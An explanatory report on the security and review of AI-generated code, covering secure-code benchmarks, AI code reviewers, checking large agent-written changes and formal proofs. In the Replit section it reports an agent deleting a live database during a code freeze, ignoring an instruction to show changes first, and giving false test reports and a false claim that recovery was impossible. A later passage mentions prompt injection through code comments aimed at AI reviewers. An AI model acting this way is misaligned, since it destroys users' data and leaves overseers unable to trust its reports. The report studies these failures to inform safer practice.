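| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The newer models write more secure code overall. But Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 only because more of its code worked. The share of working code that still had a security hole was almost the same for both models. Someone who accepted every Fable 5.1 patch that passed the ordinary tests would have accepted 156 patches, 89 of them with a security hole.

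The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure exactly because Endor Labs told the agents to follow good security practice, left out tasks with unfair tests and didn't count solutions that a model had memorised or copied. The rates don't apply to ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that programmers had got wrong. They also don't show that agents are worse than people, since the original human-written code failed the security tests in every task.

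Haynes estimates that having people read all 156 patches to find the bad ones would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent. This assumes that a reviewer can find the hole in half an hour. The programmers who originally shipped these features missed it, so the true cost could be higher.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* comes closer to ordinary vibe coding because its instructions never mention security. Wu, Ge and colleagues, who work mainly at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore, turned 150 known flaws into 450 tasks, from filling in a function to rebuilding thousands of lines. Five of the six models wrote working code about 90% of the time. The most secure model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of tasks.

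The models did best at preventing memory errors, producing code that worked and was secure in 34% of attempts. For flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, the figure was 0.7%. Good programmers routinely check the limits of a memory block, but deciding who may see a customer's address requires knowing how people will use the software, which the agent has to guess if the user doesn't say.

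Wu, Ge and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its code worked almost as often as before. Two other models gained about 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Any vibe coder can easily take this precaution. However, information leaks remained among the flaws that the models were worst at preventing, and a general request for secure code doesn't specify which data is private.

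Both benchmarks give an agent a single task in an existing project, while people often build an app over many sessions. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, argue that evaluations should also cover repeated sessions and multi-step attacks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) studied publicly deployed apps and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. It rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. It also found that agents often recognised a risk and produced the insecure code anyway.

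### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build and run apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin reported it on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. Lemkin also complained that the agent had produced fake data and false reports about its tests, according to NDTV.

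According to SFist (2025), Lemkin shared screenshots in which the agent acknowledged an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" and said it had disregarded it, so he hadn't simply chosen to skip review. Reviewing the app's code afterwards wouldn't have saved the database, because the agent did the damage while it was working. Seeing the action in advance could have saved it, but only if the agent had been unable to proceed without his approval, and an instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee that.

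Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating the databases that agents work on from live ones. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and developed a mode in which people can plan with the agent without risking live code. The separation would probably have prevented this loss even if nobody had been paying attention. Lemkin recovered the data himself after the agent had told him that restoring it wouldn't work, and he might have given up if he had relied on that answer.

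### Moltbook's missing rule

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In early 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change everything in its database. CPO Magazine reports that the database held about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,000 private messages. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

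Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a key to its Supabase database. That is normal and safe if the database also has rules about which users can see which rows. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to everything, but the site would have looked the same to its users with or without them.

Schlicht's statement is about who wrote the code, so it doesn't prove that nobody read it. If someone did, they missed the problem or didn't act on it. Reading every line might not have been enough, because the fault was a missing rule and the key looked correct. But Wiz found the exposure with what Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* calls a "simple non-intrusive security review", so a short check by someone who knew Supabase would probably have prevented the leak. The models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*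 almost never avoided this kind of flaw, even though it can be easy to fix once someone points it out.

### Rules against human review, and rules requiring it

Some professional teams have deliberately stopped reading code. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to Newman and colleagues. They say StrongDM and OpenAI have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, guidelines from the Linux-based operating system Debian and the security nonprofit OWASP require human review of every pull request, for security and so that a person takes responsibility.

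Banning the reading of code could have one advantage over neglecting it. A team that expects a colleague to read each change may rely on that colleague to catch faults its tests would miss, which leaves a gap if the colleague approves the change without reading it. A team that knows nobody will read the code has a stronger reason to write down what the software must do and to build checks for it. It can also spend the time it saves on those checks. In Haynes's example, reading the 156 patches would take 78 hours.

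The checks would have to be much better than the ones most vibe coders use. Hidden tests caught flaws that agents had missed in their own testing, so a team needs some tests that the coding agent didn't write and can't see. Somebody also has to decide who may see which data, then test those limits, for instance by logging in as one customer and trying to open another's order. The team can also restrict what the software can damage if mistakes still get through. Willison praises Claude Artifacts, an Anthropic tool for building small apps, because it runs the code in a locked-down part of the web page that can't contact other sites. Such a restriction works whether or not anyone has read the code, but it would rule out most of what a company like StrongDM sells.

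Requiring human review doesn't guarantee security either. People wrote and shipped every vulnerability in SusVibes, and requiring approval doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the code carefully. Debian's and OWASP's rules are most justified when a reviewer knows something the tests don't cover, such as which of Moltbook's messages were private.

Their other reason is responsibility, which applies even if people find no more faults than machines do. When software leaks a customer's data, the customer needs a person or company to explain what happened and put it right. A company can accept that duty for code that nobody has read, as it does for parts bought from a supplier. But its staff will find it harder to explain the failure, and they may have to ask the agent that caused it.

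## AI systems as code reviewers

A team that can't read all its code can have an AI system review it. At the customer-support software firm, AI came to review more pull requests than people did. AI review can point out faults that people would miss, but it can also lead people to stop checking the code themselves.

### From the diff to a comment

Suppose the online shop was charging tax twice, and an agent fixed the bug by changing how the checkout adds up an order. A typical AI reviewer checks the change in five steps.

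1. It reads the diff and related files, such as the code for gift cards, which the diff doesn't touch.
2. It lists possible faults, for example that orders paid partly by gift card now escape tax.
3. It tries to confirm each fault, ideally by running the checkout with such an order.
4. It drops the faults it can't confirm and ranks the rest by severity.
5. It comments on the relevant lines, or approves or blocks the change.

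Code Review, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, with more agents for larger changes. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Simpler reviewers, such as the one in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, are little more than one prompt and a script that turns the model's answer into comments.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained its own reviewer. A model that could search the whole project and run code caught more critical faults than one that saw only the diff, and it raised fewer false alarms. They also trained the reviewer to hold back doubtful findings, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their formula, the value of posting a comment is

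*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes, but one with a 20% chance is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14, so the reviewer should keep it back. One in five of those withheld comments would have been right, so a review without comments doesn't mean the code has no faults.

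### Advising and approving

Most AI reviewers only advise. Anthropic's tool, for example, comments on code but leaves approval to a person. Meta's RADAR also approves code changes. Adams and colleagues list the kinds of edit that RADAR's AI reviewer treats as safe, such as deleting unused code or adding logging. Some mechanical edits, made by programs that Meta has vetted in advance, skip even the AI review.

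An AI reviewer that only advises developers needs to leave out low-confidence comments, because developers stop reading comments from a tool that flags every possible problem. If the tool's review decides whether code is merged, it needs to include those comments, since any real fault it leaves out gets through. A team that merges any code the AI reviewer didn't comment on is using the tool for approval, even though its makers may have tuned it to omit low-confidence comments.

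### Anthropic's figures for its own tool

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that get substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its Code Review tool internally. The tool finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

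Anthropic published these figures to launch the product, and they omit the most important measures, which are how many faults the tool missed and whether fewer faults reached users. The 54% apparently includes the tool's own comments, so it could rise even if people were commenting less. Engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect, so the figure for incorrect comments may be too low. The one-line change is better evidence that the tool can help, since people tend to approve such changes quickly, but Anthropic picked the example.

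### How many faults do AI reviewers miss?

To measure how often AI reviewers miss faults, researchers need code with known faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work the model does before answering. The models could run code but had no internet access.

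| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all 810 reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. By the stricter tests, about 17% of the agent-written Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If a team used reviewers with these average error rates to decide what to merge, about 11% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. That is a real improvement for a low price, about nine cents per Opus review, but a poor basis for merging code unread.

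The sample was deliberately hard, because the tests had already caught the easier faults. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. No people reviewed the same patches, and human reviewers might have missed even more. Shen and colleagues' company, Trust My Bot, makes a tool that puts every change through AI review, so the poor results don't make its product look better.

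AI reviewers can also reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. A team therefore can't assume that a reviewer's error rates on one kind of code will apply to the team's own code.

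### What happened in projects that adopted AI review

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the reviewer that GitHub added to Copilot in February 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare 689 maintainers of Python projects who began using it with others who hadn't. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

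Xu and colleagues interpret this as a heavier burden, but the figures could also mean that the tool let maintainers get through more work. Copilot may have written some of the extra comments. Maintainers may also have turned the tool on because they expected more pull requests. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising.

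People's pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them, though the advantage was smaller for larger pull requests. Bots' pull requests merged more slowly when Copilot reviewed them, but Xu and colleagues compared both groups with all the pull requests Copilot hadn't reviewed, most of which came from people. Bots' pull requests may therefore take longer to merge whether or not Copilot reviews them. Most of these bots followed fixed rules and weren't coding agents.

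*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. It compares the period before AI review with two later periods, the first with simpler AI reviewers and the second with agents that could explore the project and run tools. Decisions became faster in the 78% of projects that adopted AI review gradually or mainly once agents arrived. The time per thousand changed lines fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 among the gradual adopters and from 10.4 to 5.9 among the later adopters. There was no clear change in projects that had rushed to adopt the simpler reviewers.

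Part of this gain could come from measuring review time per thousand lines, since a two-day review counts as 10 days per thousand lines if the change is 200 lines long, but only 5 if it is 400. Zhong and colleagues found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so the figure could fall even if reviews took just as long. But in the same two groups, reviews that agents started were also less likely to last more than two days, so some of the speedup is probably real.

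Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the process and didn't count faults. The signs include an empty description, a change of more than 500 lines, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. The last sign accounts for most of the difference between AI and human review, appearing in 53% of reviews involving agents and 16% of those by people alone. A tool that reviews every pull request triggers this sign however good its reviews are. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI makes review worse, and it can't show whether more faults got through.

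*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that had received review comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests where only automated reviewers had commented and 68% of the 1,176 where only people had. Of 98 pull requests closed without merging after only automated comments, 60% had received mostly "noise", meaning comments without keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security holes.

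This doesn't show that noisy comments kept the pull requests from being merged. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure the noise in merged pull requests, where it may have been just as high. People may also have left no comments because the change didn't interest them. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop bad code.

Whether developers act on a comment is a better sign of its usefulness. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted people's suggestions more often than AI agents'. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 1% to 19% of those from various AI tools. OpenAI reports a rate of 53% for its own reviewer, possibly because the reviewer was trained to post fewer doubtful comments.

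### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that human review should no longer be mandatory for most changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

Monperrus first argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge. For defects, he relies largely on research from 2022 and 2023 and on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write fixes. Shen and colleagues' experiment tests newer models on reviewing itself, with much less encouraging results. AI reviews also vary from run to run, although Monperrus calls them "deterministic". In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for planted errors, and two reviews by the same model overlapped by only about half. Agents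 can write explanations, but knowledge spreads only if colleagues read them. Monperrus admits that teams might need pair programming or mentoring to replace the conversations they lose.

The second claim is that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and start approving changes without scrutiny. The silent approvals at the customer-support software firm fit this prediction. But at Chen and Stratton's firms, where output grew less, reviewers wrote more comments per change, so a decline in scrutiny isn't inevitable. Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI review had less trouble keeping up with the volume of code.

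The third claim is that human review now costs more than it is worth. If half an hour of a programmer's time costs $50, even Anthropic's AI review, at $15 to $25, saves money if it replaces the human review. The value of the human review depends on which faults a person would still catch after the AI, and Monperrus does not estimate this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone. These findings support adding AI to human review more than replacing human review with AI.

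Monperrus's case is strongest for routine changes, which Meta already merges without human review. Experts at Meta examined the incidents that RADAR's changes caused and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though they were judging their own company's system in hindsight. Monperrus extends the argument to most bug fixes and new features, which goes well beyond this evidence.

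### Do models miss their own mistakes?

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may misinterpret the task the same way both times. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 agent pull requests on GitHub with an AI review, and in 84% of them the same product had written and reviewed the code. Three of the four products compared left about 60% more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products, so these products don't seem to approve their own code without scrutiny. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and comment counts don't measure how many faults the reviews missed.

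In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed and corrected its own solutions and the other model's without running them.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
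| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired most of its own faults. Claude repaired a few more of GPT-5.5's faults, but it was also better at these programming problems. A different reviewer was no better than Claude at repairing Claude's faults and did more damage to correct code. These results give little sign that models are especially likely to miss their own mistakes, though ten faulty solutions are too few to rule it out.

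OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in code from Codex, which runs on the same underlying model as the reviewer. The two may share blind spots, or the faults remaining in Codex's code may be harder for anyone to find. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to have an equally capable model from another company review the same code.

A second model can help by finding different faults. In Song's experiment, Claude wrote the material, and one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The planted errors also weren't mistakes that Claude would naturally make, only a third of the material was code, and Song had to discard some unreliable records.

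*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code written by a model from the same family needs an external reference, such as a written specification. This seems sensible even if shared blind spots turn out to be small, because some requirements can't be inferred from code. For example, neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 can determine from an online shop's code alone whether the shop is supposed to tax gift cards.

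### Accountability and deference

When a person approves a change, there is a record of who was supposed to have looked at it. If an AI system approves it, responsibility moves to whoever set the system's rules. Parts of Meta set their own risk thresholds for RADAR, so the person who chose a threshold may have to answer for a change they never saw. Monperrus accepts that automated approval leaves a gap in accountability, but argues that companies can govern it like any other automated check. This argument is reasonable for a formatting change, but less so for a change to who can see customers' addresses.

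Automated approval also gives attackers a new target. They could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the AI reviewer to ignore a security hole. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

If people still approve changes, they may defer to the AI reviewer. Suppose the AI misses 45% of faulty changes, as Opus 5.5 did at high effort, and a person working alone misses 40%. If they miss faults independently, only 18% get past both (0.45 × 0.40). But if the person approves everything the AI passes, at least 45% get through, compared with 40% if the person had worked alone.

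Zhong and colleagues found signs of such deference. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspecting in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then replied with one short comment. One maintainer couldn't reproduce the bug but wrote that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. Short replies don't prove that people had stopped reading, because 61% of human-only reviews in one group of projects also ended after a single exchange.

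Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. A team could reduce that risk by hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has written their own. The team would lose much of the time that AI review saves, so this makes most sense for changes that could do serious damage.

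## Checking larger changes

A reviewer can form an independent opinion of a 60-line fix in half an hour. Coding agents now also return changes of several thousand lines, which few reviewers have time to read in full.

### Reading speed before AI

A common guideline for programmers is to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It comes largely from *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), in which Jason Cohen reports a study of 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers there found fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was larger than this or when they read more than about 500 lines an hour.

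However, nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose reviewers find four defects in a 200-line change and five in a 1,000-line change, so the number found per thousand lines falls from 20 to 5. If the larger change had 20 defects, the reviewers missed 15 of them. If it was mostly routine code and had only six, they missed one. Cohen's company also sold the review tool that Cisco used.

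Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009) could count the defects that reviews missed, because its programmers also logged those that surfaced later. Programmers who read no more than 200 lines an hour caught over half of the defects, but they were checking their own short course exercises. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), a study at Microsoft, found that a smaller share of review comments was useful on changes that touched more files.

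This is fairly good evidence that reviewers find fewer defects when they hurry. The evidence that the size of a change itself lowers detection is weaker, and the 400-line limit is only a rule of thumb.

### Agents take on longer tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need for it, however long the agent runs. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

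*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

*P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 98% of one-hour tasks, 83% of eight-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour tasks. So the changes that take longest to read are also the most likely to be wrong.

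*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that in METR's original data, the length of tasks AI models could finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's latest estimates are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year, while people's reading speed stays the same.

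The exact lengths are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, that a computer can score most of the results, and that the human times come from people new to the project. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on the jobs its own employees give them. A week-long horizon is a reason to try giving agents much larger jobs, but it doesn't mean that an agent can do a maintainer's work for a week.

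OpenAI's engineers seem to be doing so. Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, focusing on 41 core contributors. Using Deng's method from METR, it had three AI models estimate how long each pull request would have taken without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each "contributor-day", one person's merged work on one day.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributor-days represented more work than an expert could do in 24 hours without a break. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, in the first quarter of data, but that was only two of 101 contributor-days, and the share was at or below 1% for the rest of 2025. The rise since then is therefore better evidence than the year-on-year comparison.

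Like Deng's ratios, these figures are only an upper limit on the time AI saved. The three models' estimates also varied, with the highest for a typical pull request 2.5 times the lowest. A day's output estimated at 24 hours of work by hand can consist of six four-hour pull requests, so the data measure how much work one person submits better than how large each change is. The total also matters to colleagues, because if checking takes an eighth as long as writing by hand, someone has three hours of review to do for that day's output.

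That review isn't necessarily done by a person. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that has handed almost all reviewing to agents. Its members can review pull requests but don't have to.

### Size and the outcome of review

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of about 33,000 agent pull requests, found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones. This could mean that agents do worse on large changes, that reviewers are stricter with them, or that reviewers didn't want to read them.

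The first explanation has some support. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes a benchmark in which three coding agents tried to repair known security holes. They succeeded in about 87% of 2,736 attempts, but in only 75% to 81% when the correct repair changed at least 14 lines or at least three separate places. Automated tests judged the repairs, so the benchmark measures the quality of the drafts but not what human reviewers would have caught.

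Nobody seems to have measured how the share of faults that reviewers catch in agents' code varies with the size of the change. The closest evidence is indirect, such as Salesforce's finding that review time on its largest pull requests levelled off or fell. An experiment could separate the effect of size from the effect of haste by planting the same fault in a 60-line change and a 2,000-line one and letting half the reviewers take as long as they want.

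### A fix, a feature and a rewrite

Suppose the online shop's agent produces three changes: the 60-line fix for the double tax, a 2,000-line feature that lets customers subscribe to monthly deliveries, and a 6,000-line rewrite of the whole checkout, which would have taken an expert a week.

Suppose a colleague reads 300 lines an hour and also has to check how functions, the named blocks that make up a program, affect each other. If a function averages 50 lines, the feature has 40 functions, which form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. The rewrite has 120 functions, which form 7,140 pairs. Suppose also that in 2% of the pairs the two functions affect each other, and that each of those pairs takes five minutes to think through.

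| | Fix | Feature | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every line | 12 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20 hours |
| Checking how functions interact | None | 1 hour 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Total | 12 minutes | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Time needed at five hours of reviewing a week | Same day | 1.6 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

The rewrite is three times as long as the feature but takes four times as long to check. The 2% figure is a guess. It would be higher in a tangled program, while in a well-organised one it would fall as the program grows, keeping checking time closer to proportional to the length of the change.

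The reviewer can check the fix in about half an hour by reading all of it, looking at the surrounding code and buying a discounted item on a test copy of the shop.

She is unlikely to get eight hours to check the feature. In two and a half hours, she could spend 80 minutes reading the 400 lines that charge cards and control who can see a subscription, then 70 minutes testing sign-up, cancellation and a failed payment. She would only skim or sample the other 1,600 lines, which produce pages and emails.

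The rewrite is too long to read, but unlike the feature, it can be compared with the old checkout, which already does what the new one should do. The team can replay 100,000 past orders through both and look into every difference. If there are none, the team can be 95% confident that the new checkout handles fewer than 3 in 100,000 orders of that kind differently. Setting this up and going through the differences might take half a day, and reading the 600 riskiest lines another two hours. The comparison can miss security flaws, because attackers don't send typical orders. It also preserves old mistakes, so if the old checkout taxed gift cards wrongly, the new one has to do the same to pass.

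Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark uses this kind of comparison for large jobs. Agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, and hidden tests compare the results with the originals. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Reading a program of that length at 300 lines an hour would take 53 hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the same model had the highest solve rate at the time, 56%. The tests therefore also caught many failures without anyone reading the code.

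### Splitting the change

The obvious way to handle an oversized change is to split it. Ten parts of 200 lines take 40 minutes each to review, which is well within the limits of the old advice, and an agent can easily split the change. The reviewer can also reject a bad design after the first part instead of discovering it at line 1,900.

But splitting the change hides some of what she needs to check. Each 200-line part of the subscription feature has four functions, which form six pairs, so the ten parts contain 60 of the 780 pairs. The other 720, or 92%, are split between two parts, so no diff shows both functions. If the part that cancels a subscription assumes that the part that charges cards has already run, each can look right on its own.

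Splitting a large change works best when the parts interact at a few well-defined points, such as a single function that all other code calls to charge a card. The reviewer can then check those points and ignore most other possible interactions between the parts. The jobs agents are starting to take on may be harder to split. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour problems.

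### Reviewing the specification and the evidence

A team can also agree on what a change must do before the agent writes it. For a change to subscription billing, that might be two pages of rules, such as "a cancelled subscription is never charged again". A colleague can read those in minutes, and an objection takes much less work to address then than after the agent has written 2,000 lines of code. An agent shouldn't write the rules from its finished code, because the rules would then probably treat its mistakes as intended behaviour.

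Rules help most when a computer can test them. The team writes a rule such as "paying part of an order with a gift card doesn't change the tax", and a program tests it on thousands of invented orders, so nobody has to work out the right total for each one. A computer could try all 1,024 combinations of the ten checkout features in seconds, but it is harder to think of rules that matter.

Models may be less help with that part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had clearly fallen short. Designing an AI evaluation and writing rules for a shop are different tasks, but both require deciding what is worth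 checking.

Reviewers can also ask the author for evidence. A summary with "all tests pass" provides little evidence, since the agent may have written weak tests. Evidence is more useful if it comes from a check the reviewer can repeat and change. For example, the reviewer of the rewritten checkout could rerun the comparison on a week of orders that the agent never had access to.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each translation had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent could try to prove anything about it, and a second agent then had to accept the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16% of CPython. It has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary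 Python code can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

How the evidence is presented to reviewers also matters. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking the mathematics behind the company's VEIL system. The team found most of the problems only after building its own tool for presenting the AI's work to human reviewers, and it recommends building such a tool early.

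### Reading by risk

If a reviewer can read only 600 of the rewrite's 6,000 lines, she should choose the ones that could do the most damage. A random sample of 600 lines has only a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs on one line, such as showing a customer someone else's address. If the agent made the same mistake in 20 places, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), so random sampling is better suited to finding repeated mistakes.

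Choosing which code to check by its risk is better only if people can tell where the risk is. Payments and permissions are obvious places to look, but reviewers can easily overlook a helper that reads the header of an uploaded file. One of the faults in lean-zip, a library with machine-checked proofs of how it compresses and decompresses files, was in code that reads a file's header. According to kirancodes.me, the code read a size from the header and reserved that much memory without checking it, although anyone can write a false size into a header. The library's proofs didn't cover that part.

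### Proofs instead of reading

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property on every input the statement covers, with a computer checking each step. Until recently, it took too much work for almost everyone. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person per year.

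In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They cover 239 entry points (small test programs that feed data into a library), an average of about 750,000 lines each. This is too much for people to read, though in principle they don't need to.

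Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If the AI writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again, so people need to trust only the checker, which is a small program. This is attractive for large changes because the statement that a person has to read can stay short while the code grows.

The new proofs are weaker than the comparison with seL4 suggests. The seL4 team proved that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic and Theorem proved mainly that programs don't crash, break the rules for using memory or fail their built-in checks, so a checkout program that taxed every order twice without crashing would pass. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees hold for inputs under 64 MB on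 a modelled computer with a RISC-V chip and Linux. The proofs are still valuable because memory errors cause many serious security holes, and Claude found bugs along the way that people had missed for years.

### What a proof leaves open

To rule out the double tax, the shop would have to prove a statement such as "the tax on every order is the rate times the taxable amount after discounts, charged once". If whoever wrote it forgot that gift cards aren't taxable, the proof would confirm the wrong total for every order that includes one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling what the software should do. They work for a verification company, so they benefit if customers believe this, but the gift-card problem exists regardless of their interest.

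A small mistake in the statement can also weaken a proof without making it fail. Succinct's project had such a mistake, but Claude proved the stronger version that the team had intended. A less conscientious agent could have proved only the weaker version, which would have been easier, and the checker would have accepted it.

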